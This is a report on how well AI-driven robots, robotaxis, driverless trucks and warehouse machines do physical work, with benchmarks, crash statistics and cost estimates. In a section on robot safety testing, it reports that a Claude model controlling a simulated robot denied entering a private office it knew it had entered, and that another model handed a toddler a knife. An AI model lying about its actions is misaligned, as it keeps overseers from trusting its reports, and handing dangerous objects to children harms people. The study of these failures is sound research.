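The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70 percent of attempts. None of them succeeded at standing up the bottles. In 180 attempts, the robot got one bottle upright six times and never got two upright. The researchers had placed the bottles near the limit of the arms' reach, which made the task unusually hard. On other tasks, many of the stronger models' failures were accidents that they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping a safe shut too early or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

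Between July and October 2026, the best score on these tasks doubled about every 54 days. The highest speed rose 4.4-fold, and the lowest cost per completed step fell to about a sixth. Four months is a short period for a trend, and the best score, already near 48 percent, can double only once more. Still, progress this fast is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that the amount of physical work robots cannot do had been shrinking by roughly 2 percent a year.

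### Apple's test of twelve tasks

The strongest result so far comes from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a paper from Apple (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026). The researchers connected an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, to a single robot arm through software called AMP1. The LLM writes a short program to move the arm, looks at the new pictures and then writes the next program. AMP1 contains no ready-made skills for grasping or placing.

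The researchers compared it with π0.5 and with FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model. Each attempted each of 12 tasks nine times on the real robot. The table shows results for five of the tasks and the total, with the average time of successful attempts.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Opus 5.5 with AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 of 9; 26 s | 9 of 9; 30 s | 9 of 9; 182 s |
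| Pack canned foods into a bin | 2 of 9; 78 s | 7 of 9; 40 s | 9 of 9; 208 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3 of 9; 143 s | 2 of 9; 79 s | 9 of 9; 403 s |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 2 of 9; 92 s | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9; 484 s |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9; 601 s |
| **All 12 tasks** | **30 of 108; 62 s** | **49 of 108; 44 s** | **104 of 108; 280 s** |

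The specialised models often picked up the wrong object, including the hammer, or kept trying a grasp that couldn't work. Opus 5.5 worked around such problems. In one attempt, the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip, so it had the arm slide the plate against the bin and push the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

The comparison was not entirely even, because AMP1 could restart the arm after a collision triggered its safety stop, whereas the same error ended a specialised model's attempt. Without restarts, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts, still almost twice FLUX's total. Apple's team also chose the tasks, and several depend more on reasoning than on dexterity. On the simplest tasks, FLUX did just as well and was several times faster.

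Opus 5.5 was also among the models that averaged less than 50 percent in Leet and colleagues' test. The tasks and robots differed, but the software connecting the LLM to the robot probably explains part of the gap. On 30 simulated tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 84.7 percent of attempts with AMP1, but another group reported 25.3 percent for the same LLM on the same tasks with different software. Ratings of what robots can do therefore apply to a particular combination of robot, model and software, and a better combination may already exist.

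The choice of LLM matters at least as much. With AMP1 and the simulated robots unchanged, the success rate on 120 tasks rose from 35.2 percent with Opus 4.5 to 82.8 percent with Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better, at 85.6 percent. By the researchers' own count, most of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as objects that the gripper could not hold.

These results weaken the distinction between exposure to LLMs and exposure to robots. The raters for the LLM indices assumed that workers had a laptop but no robot, so they gave packing cans a score of zero. The same kind of LLM can now pack cans if someone connects it to a robot arm. It did so without any robot demonstrations, which suggests that the shortage of robot data may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed.

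### Programming a robot dog

LLMs have improved fastest at the part of robotics work done at a keyboard. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Only one team could use Claude, and it took about half as long as the other team on the tasks both completed.

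In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, published in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, which included connecting to the robot's sensors. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361. Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, though robotics experts would presumably have narrowed the gap.

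Opus 4.7 still could not make the robot fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it all the way back. People using the manufacturer's hand controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift off course and corrected the robot at once. The robot was capable of fetching the ball without a person steering it, since a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

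The result also suggests that LLMs could lower part of the cost of integrating robots, namely connecting the machine and writing its software. Someone would still have to install the safety barriers and rearrange the shelves.

### Misreading a room

A robot in a shop or a home must also avoid doing harm while it works. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in December 2026. They presented five Claude models with six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with each model controlling a simulated robot.

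The models nearly always behaved well in written tests but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling robots. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often a real robot would fail. The comparison between text and simulation is more useful. An LLM can state that a toddler should not be given a knife and still give the toddler one if it misjudges what is in the room. A written test would not reveal this problem, which is a reason to doubt ratings of robots' abilities based on what an LLM can say about a task.

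The same study collects past forecasts of household and general-purpose robots. A Wall Street analyst interviewed by *TIME* in 1983 expected personal robots to find a real market in about a decade. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Moravec expected general-purpose robots by about 2010, and that forecast also failed. In 2025 Physical Intelligence's founders described a 15-year timeline, which would end in 2040.

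This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It is weaker evidence of what current robots can do, because the forecasters of 1983 had no machine that could pack cans on request. One explanation, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, is that forecasters often jump between research ideas, laboratory demonstrations and actual use, which proceed on very different time scales. Brooks estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years just to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

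### What a success rate means on a shift

A success rate that sounds high can mean constant interruptions at work. If a robot makes *n* picks and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected failures = n × (1 − p)

If the robot succeeds on 95 percent of 1,000 picks, it fails 50 times, or about once every ten minutes of an eight-hour shift. The table shows what this could mean for staffing if a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure. The last column is an upper limit because it is calculated as if failures never happen at the same moment.

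| Success per pick | Failures in 1,000 picks | Human help needed | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 100 minutes | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 minutes | 240 |

Going from 95 to 99 percent cuts the human work by four-fifths. Some firms already organise work this way. One customer of Physical Intelligence has a remote intervention team and reports that the team gets less tired with the newer π0.6 model.

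Robots are less likely to complete tasks with several steps. If a robot must get all ten steps of a job right and succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes the job about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Retries help if the robot detects the failure. If every failed pick got a second try with the same 95 percent chance of success, only 2 or 3 of the 1,000 picks would fail twice. But an object that is too slippery to grip once will probably be too slippery again. Robots also fail to detect some of their own failures. In almost all of AMP1's failed attempts on one group of simulated tasks, the LLM stopped because it wrongly classified the task as complete. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute this mostly to unclear instructions, but a warehouse's instructions can be unclear too, and an undetected mistake may reach the customer.

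Laboratory tests are usually too small to show whether a robot is reliable enough to work a shift. A robot with a true success rate of 72 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all nine attempts of a nine-attempt test. To be reasonably confident that a robot fails no more than once in 1,000 picks, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Demonstration videos are even weaker evidence. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do.

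### What the laboratory leaves out

Speed matters more at work than in most tests. At 182 seconds a time, Opus 5.5 could put a cube and a banana in a bowl about 158 times in eight hours. FLUX could do it 960 times, and a person could presumably do it far more often. With Opus 5.5, the arm moved for 44 of the 182 seconds and spent the rest waiting for the LLM. Without the wait, it could do the task about 650 times in eight hours.

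LLMs also think too slowly to control some kinds of physical work. AMP1 cannot change a movement once it has begun, so it is best suited to stationary objects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra missed an object on a moving conveyor belt, a common piece of equipment in warehouses. Balancing a walking robot is harder still. Berman and colleagues estimate that it takes about 83 corrections a second, while the LLMs they tested could make one every few seconds.

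The tests are also short. Researchers reset the table after each attempt, but a stocker has to work around the mess left by the previous mistake. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, but a shift lasts about fifty times that long. Few of these tests measure how often a machine breaks down over months of use. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real robot arms after 33 attempts because Astra kept issuing commands for unsafe movements that damaged the equipment.

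A success rate also counts all failures equally. A dropped banana and a dropped jar of acid are each one failed attempt, although an employer might accept fifty dropped bananas in a shift but no dropped jars of acid.

Laboratory tests may, in one respect, make robots look worse than they would be at work. Most of the LLM tests gave the model no chance to practise, whereas a packing robot would repeat similar movements all day. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise each RoboDojo task up to 48 times and keep notes and code from its attempts. Success on new arrangements of the same tasks rose from 26.4 to 84.1 percent, above every specialised model on the leaderboard, and the software queried the LLM half as many times.

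That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the practice five times for each task and used the most successful run. The simulator also reported to the LLM whether each attempt had succeeded. In a warehouse, a person or another machine would have to check each box to provide the same feedback.

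## Driverless taxis and trucks in service

Driverless taxis have a much longer record in service than the robot arms in laboratory tests. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had passed 300 million miles without a human driver by late October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Economists once used driving as a standard example of manual work that computers couldn't do, so this is direct evidence against the claim that AI can do only cognitive work. But the record covers a limited set of roads, and driverless trucks have done far less.

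### How a driverless vehicle works

A driverless vehicle repeats these steps many times a second:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras record signs, lights and lane markings. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which also work in the dark.
2. **Locating itself.** Software compares the sensor readings with a detailed map to find the vehicle's position to within centimetres. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to put the vehicle in the wrong lane.
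3. **Predicting.** AI models identify the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby and estimate where each could go in the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait or step out, so the software has to allow for both.
4. **Planning.** The software compares possible paths and chooses one that keeps a safe distance, obeys traffic law and still makes progress.
5. **Control.** A computer turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

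Waymo uses all three kinds of sensor, while Tesla relies on cameras and trains one large neural network to do most of the steps.

If the software can't find a safe path, or a sensor fails, the vehicle slows down, pulls over if it can, and alerts remote staff. This fallback is useful, but a taxi that stops in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine creates a new hazard.

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

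d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is how hard it brakes. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 33 metres if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. With a reaction time of half a second, it stops in about 20 metres. A loaded truck at 65 mph might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs about 120 metres even with the faster reaction. A truck's sensors therefore have to recognise a stopped car or a piece of tyre much further ahead than a city taxi's do.

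### Why driving came before handwork

Every driverless service has an operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its vehicles are designed to run. Waymo maps its roads in advance and adds new areas in stages. It starts with trials on closed courses and phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and usually carries its own employees before the public. Unlike a human taxi driver, a Waymo car can't take a passenger to an unfamiliar town, however well it drives in San Francisco.

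Driving is easier to automate when vehicles are limited to certain places and conditions. Roads were also already fairly uniform, with painted lanes, standard signs and shared rules, while homes and shop shelves have nothing similar. Driving also takes simpler movements than stocking shelves. A driver controls only the steering, brakes and accelerator and mostly tries to avoid contact, whereas a stocker handles objects all day, and each may slip, bend or break differently.

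Data is also easier to collect for driving than for robot arms, because a car with sensors can record examples whenever a person drives it, while someone usually has to guide an arm through each demonstration. Driving also fills most of a taxi driver's shift, so a company that automates it no longer needs someone in the vehicle for most of the day.

On the other hand, driving has to be far more reliable than most handwork. A warehouse might accept a robot that drops one item in a thousand, but no city would accept a taxi that injured someone once in a thousand trips. Human drivers in Waymo's main cities have a crash that injures someone about once every 256,000 miles, according to the estimate Waymo uses for comparison, or about once every 60,000 trips at Waymo's average trip length in California.

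### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas. The scope of two recalls described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) suggests that its fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November. Bloomberg's estimates from September, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf).

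In early 2026 Waymo gave about 400,000 paid rides a week and expected to pass a million by the end of the year, according to the business news site Quartz. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous peak, in April, so growth in Waymo's biggest market had slowed.

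If a full-time ride-hailing driver makes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, California's driverless rides equal the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each giving as many rides as the California cars do now, would do the work of roughly 40,000. About 2.2 million people drive heavy trucks in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Quartz counts ride-hailing drivers in the millions, many of them part-time. Robotaxis are a real business, but still a small part of driving for a living. These estimates don't measure how many drivers have lost work or pay, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

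S&P Global expects driverless vehicles to provide about 10 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers around 2041, Quartz reports. That would be faster than Anthropic's estimate for robots in general, which is 40 years.

It is not yet clear whether robotaxis are cheaper than human drivers. Early in 2026 an average Waymo ride in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 on Uber and $15.47 on Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. S&P expects a robotaxi ride eventually to cost over 60 percent less than a ride with a human driver. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence about the cost of a ride, because the loss includes other businesses and a company building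 up its fleet would lose money even if each ride were profitable.

Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of those third-quarter miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

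Tesla has run its ride-hailing service both with and without employees in the car. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Tesla started giving some rides there without one in January 2026. In the Bay Area at about the same time, the service still used employees as drivers, according to The Rideshare Guy. Rides cost an average of $8.17, but passengers waited about 15 minutes, nearly three times as long as for a Waymo. Because these cars had paid drivers, the low fares are not evidence that automation is cheap. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) notes that Tesla also wants to let owners add their own cars to its network. That could increase the number of robotaxis quickly, provided the cars can drive unsupervised.

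China also has large driverless taxi services. Baidu, the internet company behind Apollo Go, reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, compared with about 400,000 a week for Waymo in early 2026. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets. Waymo has published by far the most detailed safety data.

### Freight without a driver

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, the best-known American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the controls in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. The observer didn't drive, but Aurora still had to pay someone to be there.

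Kodiak, a competitor, started in an even simpler setting, with trucks that carry sand on private roads in the Texas oil fields. In spring 2026 it completed a programme on Interstate 70 in Ohio, its first operation outside the southern "sunbelt" states (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Both companies chose simple roads to start on. Texas has long, straight freeways and little snow, and private roads have almost no pedestrians or oncoming commuters.

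Waymo's experience suggests that freeways are harder to drive on than they look. They have no crossings and few people on foot, but the speeds are higher, a truck takes much longer to stop, and pulling over may be impossible where there is no shoulder. A rare mistake can also do far more damage.

The possible savings from driverless trucks are large. US rules require truck drivers to take 10 hours off after 11 hours of driving. A 1,000-mile trip at 60 mph takes about 17 hours of driving, so one person needs at least 27 hours. A driverless truck could do it in 17, plus stops for fuel. Industry representatives quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) say the trucks could run nearly 24 hours a day. A trucking company might therefore save money even if the technology cost as much per hour as a driver, because each truck would carry more freight.

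### Crash rates

The main peer-reviewed safety study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that they also had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

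Waymo has since applied the same method to more driving. The comparison is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

The Waymo crash data come from reports that federal rules require the company to file. The crash rate for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. Waymo's researchers adjust this rate to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, and they count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

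The table gives crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, up to December 2025. Waymo's safety page is the source.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |
| **All four** | **0.71** | **3.90** | **82%** |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the human rate in San Francisco is almost four times the rate in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the estimate for human drivers, but that estimate would have to be badly wrong in every city to erase the difference. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.65 and the reduction would still be 73 percent.

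Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by type of crash. Its cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 262. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 57 and 102, a much smaller improvement. Presumably this is because a robotaxi can avoid running a red light but can't do much to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

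A September 2026 update extends the record to 270 million miles and five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The reduction in injury crashes has held steady as the fleet has grown and moved into new areas.

The reduction in the worst crashes is less certain than these percentages suggest, because such crashes are rare. Over the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 38. Three more such crashes would have lowered the reduction from 92 percent to 84 percent. Deaths are even rarer. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to only about three. It will take much more driving to establish how much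 Waymo reduces deaths.

The human rate is also an average that includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers, so a sober professional might do better. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed to them, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cautioned that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the results provide little evidence about freeway driving.

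Waymo's employees did the research, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it. The company publishes the identifying numbers of the federal crash reports, so outsiders can examine which crashes it counted. Part of the research was a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, and California's regulator keeps its own count. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026 (6.0 per million miles), down from 291 in the second quarter. Most of these must have been minor, because the state counts any contact.

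On balance, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. It doesn't show that other companies' cars are equally safe. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The Waymo evidence also doesn't show that driverless trucks are safe, because trucks differ from Waymo's cars in speed, weight and the types of road they use, and no truck company has a comparable record.

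### Closed lanes, school buses and police signals

A driverless car can have a low crash rate and still fail at parts of driving. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. Another had driven onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

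Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. Waymo has stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted these rides for more than two months earlier in the year, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the risk that they would drive into construction zones, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

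Waymo issued two more recalls in November, each apparently covering its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo was still working to fix at the end of the month.

Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

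In most of these cases, a temporary signal, such as a row of cones, a police officer's hand or the stop arm on a bus, overrode the normal rules of the road. People usually understand such signals even in arrangements they have never seen. The cars seem to cope less well with them than with ordinary traffic, although the incidents are rare compared with the millions of miles driven each month.

The recalls also show that a software fault can affect thousands of driverless cars at once, unlike one human driver's bad habit. A repair can reach thousands of cars at once too. Until it is ready, the company can restrict where the cars operate. Keeping them off freeways makes them safer but less useful, especially for trips to airports and distant suburbs. A trucking company would lose nearly all its business if its driverless trucks couldn't use freeways.

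### The work that people still do

Robotaxis still need people, but mostly outside the car. If a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, its software sends pictures and a question to a remote assistance worker. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest another route, but the car's own software continues to steer and brake.

Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, even though the number of collisions fell sharply.

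The state's figures don't include the length of each stop, so the work involved can only be estimated roughly. At two minutes each, the stops would take about 5,400 hours of work per quarter, or about 10 full-time jobs; at ten minutes each, about 27,000 hours, or about 52 jobs. The true staffing is certainly higher, because some workers must be waiting when calls come in, day and night. Even several hundred remote workers would be far fewer than the 4,500 full-time drivers who could give the same number of rides.

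The earlier break-even example assumed that a hypothetical taxi cost $45,000 a year for supervision, maintenance and power, which looks too pessimistic about supervision. The average Waymo car in California stops for remote help less than once a day, so this help probably accounts for only a small part of that sum. Cleaning, charging, repairs and insurance may now be larger costs. Hubbard points out that remote assistance rises with miles driven rather than the number of rides, so empty trips also add to the cost.

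At the depots, people plug in cars, inspect them, and clean up after passengers. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked at several of Waymo's San Francisco depots. A human taxi driver does much of this work between fares. When there is no driver, someone else does the cleaning, possibly for a contractor and at different pay. Robots still do this kind of physical work badly, because every mess is different.

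Truck drivers do even more besides driving. They inspect the truck, secure the load, attach trailers, handle delivery papers and wait at loading docks. Many freight plans therefore use driverless trucks only between depots beside the freeway, and human drivers take the trailers through town at each end.

How much those other tasks matter depends on the length of the trip. The hours below are invented, and 40 miles of each trip are on local roads.

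| Part of the job | 150-mile trip | 500-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| Loading, inspection and paperwork | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Local roads at 20 mph | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Freeway at 60 mph | 1.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| **Share of the time a freeway-only truck could take over** | **31%** | **66%** |

Long-haul drivers are therefore much more exposed than those who make short deliveries, although an exposure index may group both into one occupation. If freight got cheaper and demand grew, there might even be more short-distance driving jobs. Those jobs would let drivers sleep at home, but a trucker in a small town halfway along a long-haul route might not be able to take one.

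### Who must be in the cab

State law largely determines where driverless vehicles can run, and California recently loosened some of its rules and tightened others. Until April 2026 it did not allow driverless vehicles above 10,001 pounds, which excluded heavy trucks. Under the new rules, a developer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing requires 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 50,000 for lighter vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

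Ten trucks could complete both phases in a year if each drove 100,000 miles. A serious company could manage that, but it is far too little driving to show how often the trucks would be in a fatal crash, since heavy trucks are in one only about once in tens of millions of miles.

The same rules let police cite a company when its car breaks traffic law. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News adds that the rules set new standards for remote staff. These requirements guarantee some human work, because a person has to answer the calls.

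A more direct way to protect drivers' jobs is to require a person in every heavy truck. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* recounts that labour groups in California have repeatedly supported bills to restrict or ban driverless trucks. The best-known bill, which the Teamsters union backed in 2023, would have required a trained human operator in driverless trucks over 10,001 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate driverless trucks.

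Unions argue that a fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and a software error at freeway speed could kill many people. They say a person on board could take over, put out warning signs after a breakdown and help anyone who was hurt. They also openly defend drivers' jobs, since trucking is one of the larger occupations that pay reasonably well without requiring a degree. The companies reply that their trucks don't get tired, drunk or distracted, that long-haul drivers are hard to recruit, and that keeping a human operator on board would remove most of the savings.

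The companies are right about the savings. If the law requires a person in the cab, the company pays for both the technology and that person's wage, and it may also lose the advantage of driving through the night.

The safety argument is more mixed. People are poor at watching a machine that almost never fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A bored operator might prevent fewer crashes than supporters of the bill expect. The case for having someone on board is stronger once the truck has stopped, because a remote worker can't change a tyre, set out warning triangles or pull somebody from a wreck.

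## Robots in warehouses and parcel delivery

Most parcels pass through a warehouse before delivery, and robots are already common there. Amazon had more than a million of them by October 2026, but only a few thousand were arms that can pick up a product or parcel. These figures come from Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, in an Ars Technica interview summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Most of the other robots carry goods from place to place, which has automated much of the movement inside Amazon's warehouses, but people still do most of the handling.

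### From the truck to the shelf

The table follows an item through a large Amazon warehouse. Not every site has all of these machines.

| Step | Machines | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading | Conveyors and some robot arms | Unload awkward loads, open boxes, check goods |
| Storing | Robots that bring shelves; Vulcan arms at a few sites | Put most items on the shelves |
| Picking | Robots that bring shelves; Vulcan and Sparrow arms | Find and take out most items |
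| Packing | Packing machines | Pack fragile or mixed orders |
| Sorting | Conveyors; Robin and Cardinal arms | Deal with jams and damaged parcels |
| Loading | Proteus robots that move carts | Load the trailers |

Robots are well suited to unloading trailers of neatly stacked boxes. Boston Dynamics sells a mobile arm called Stretch that grips boxes with suction cups and sets them on a conveyor. Torn boxes and loads that have shifted on the road are harder for robots to unload.

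Amazon stores many of its smaller items in pods, which are fabric bookcases about 2.5 metres tall. A flat robot called Hercules drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker. According to Amazon, Hercules finds its position by reading coded markers on the floor, and central software coordinates the robots' movements. The worker puts each item wherever it fits, so a book may end up beside a bottle of shampoo. Scattering the stock makes it less likely that several workers will need the same pod at once.

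### Why shelves moved first

Amazon got its first shelf-moving robots by buying Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Ten years later, it introduced Proteus, a robot that moves wheeled carts through areas where people work.

Moving shelves was a good task to automate first because every pod has the same underside, so one lifting movement works for all of them. Picking up items is harder, since a single warehouse may stock more than a million different products and each could need a different grip. Amazon could leave that work to people and still save a lot, because they no longer had to walk the aisles. It also keeps people off the floor where Hercules drives, so the robot rarely has to allow for somebody stepping into its path.

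The robots needed little information about the goods to do any of this. The million robots are therefore better evidence that machines can take over physical work than that AI can. Amazon's robot arms are a better test of AI because they depend on it to interpret camera images.

### Putting items on shelves

Amazon's employees put items into pods more than 14 billion times a year, according to Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, a study by Amazon's robotics researchers. They describe the version of the Vulcan robot that does this work:

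1. A person takes items out of a plastic tote, checks them and places them on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots.
2. Cameras photograph the pod. Software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin and matches a bin to one of up to 32 waiting items.
3. A separate machine pulls aside the elastic bands that hold the bin's contents in place.
4. The robot slides a thin metal plank into the bin and pushes the contents to one side, using force sensors to detect resistance.
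5. Small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the new item into the gap.

In 100,000 attempts at one warehouse, the robots succeeded 85.9 percent of the time. In another 9.3 percent, the item stayed safely in the gripper for a later try. The remaining 4.8 percent caused a problem that someone had to fix, usually an item on the floor. The success rate was 90.7 percent when the bin had enough room and 66.7 percent when the robot had to push things aside.

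In March 2025 the robots each stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. A person feeding three robots could get 672 items stored in an hour, 2.8 times as many as by hand. But at these rates the three robots would cause about 38 problems an hour. If each problem took half a minute to fix, output would fall to about 510 items per hour of human work, and if each took two minutes, to about 300, only a little better than storing by hand. Counting technicians' time would lower it further. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't count the items that people drop.

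Amazon mainly wants Vulcan for the highest and lowest shelves, where people have to climb or crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would make the human workers 4.5 percent faster.

### Why picking is harder

A robot that stores goods can choose among dozens of items and bins, but a robot that picks an order must get a particular item out of a particular bin, even if it is behind three other items.

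Amazon held contests in robotic picking from 2015 to 2017. The 2016 winner could handle about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The robot's designers concluded that picking from cluttered spaces was still an open problem.

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot that takes items off shelves with a suction cup, which Amazon tried out on real orders from October 2024 to March 2025. Pulling an item sideways off a shelf can drag its neighbours along and make them fall, whereas gravity helps keep the other items in place when a robot lifts one out of an open box. The narrow side of an item often faces outwards, which leaves little surface for the suction cup. The robot also sometimes confused products in nearly identical packaging, such as black and white earbuds.

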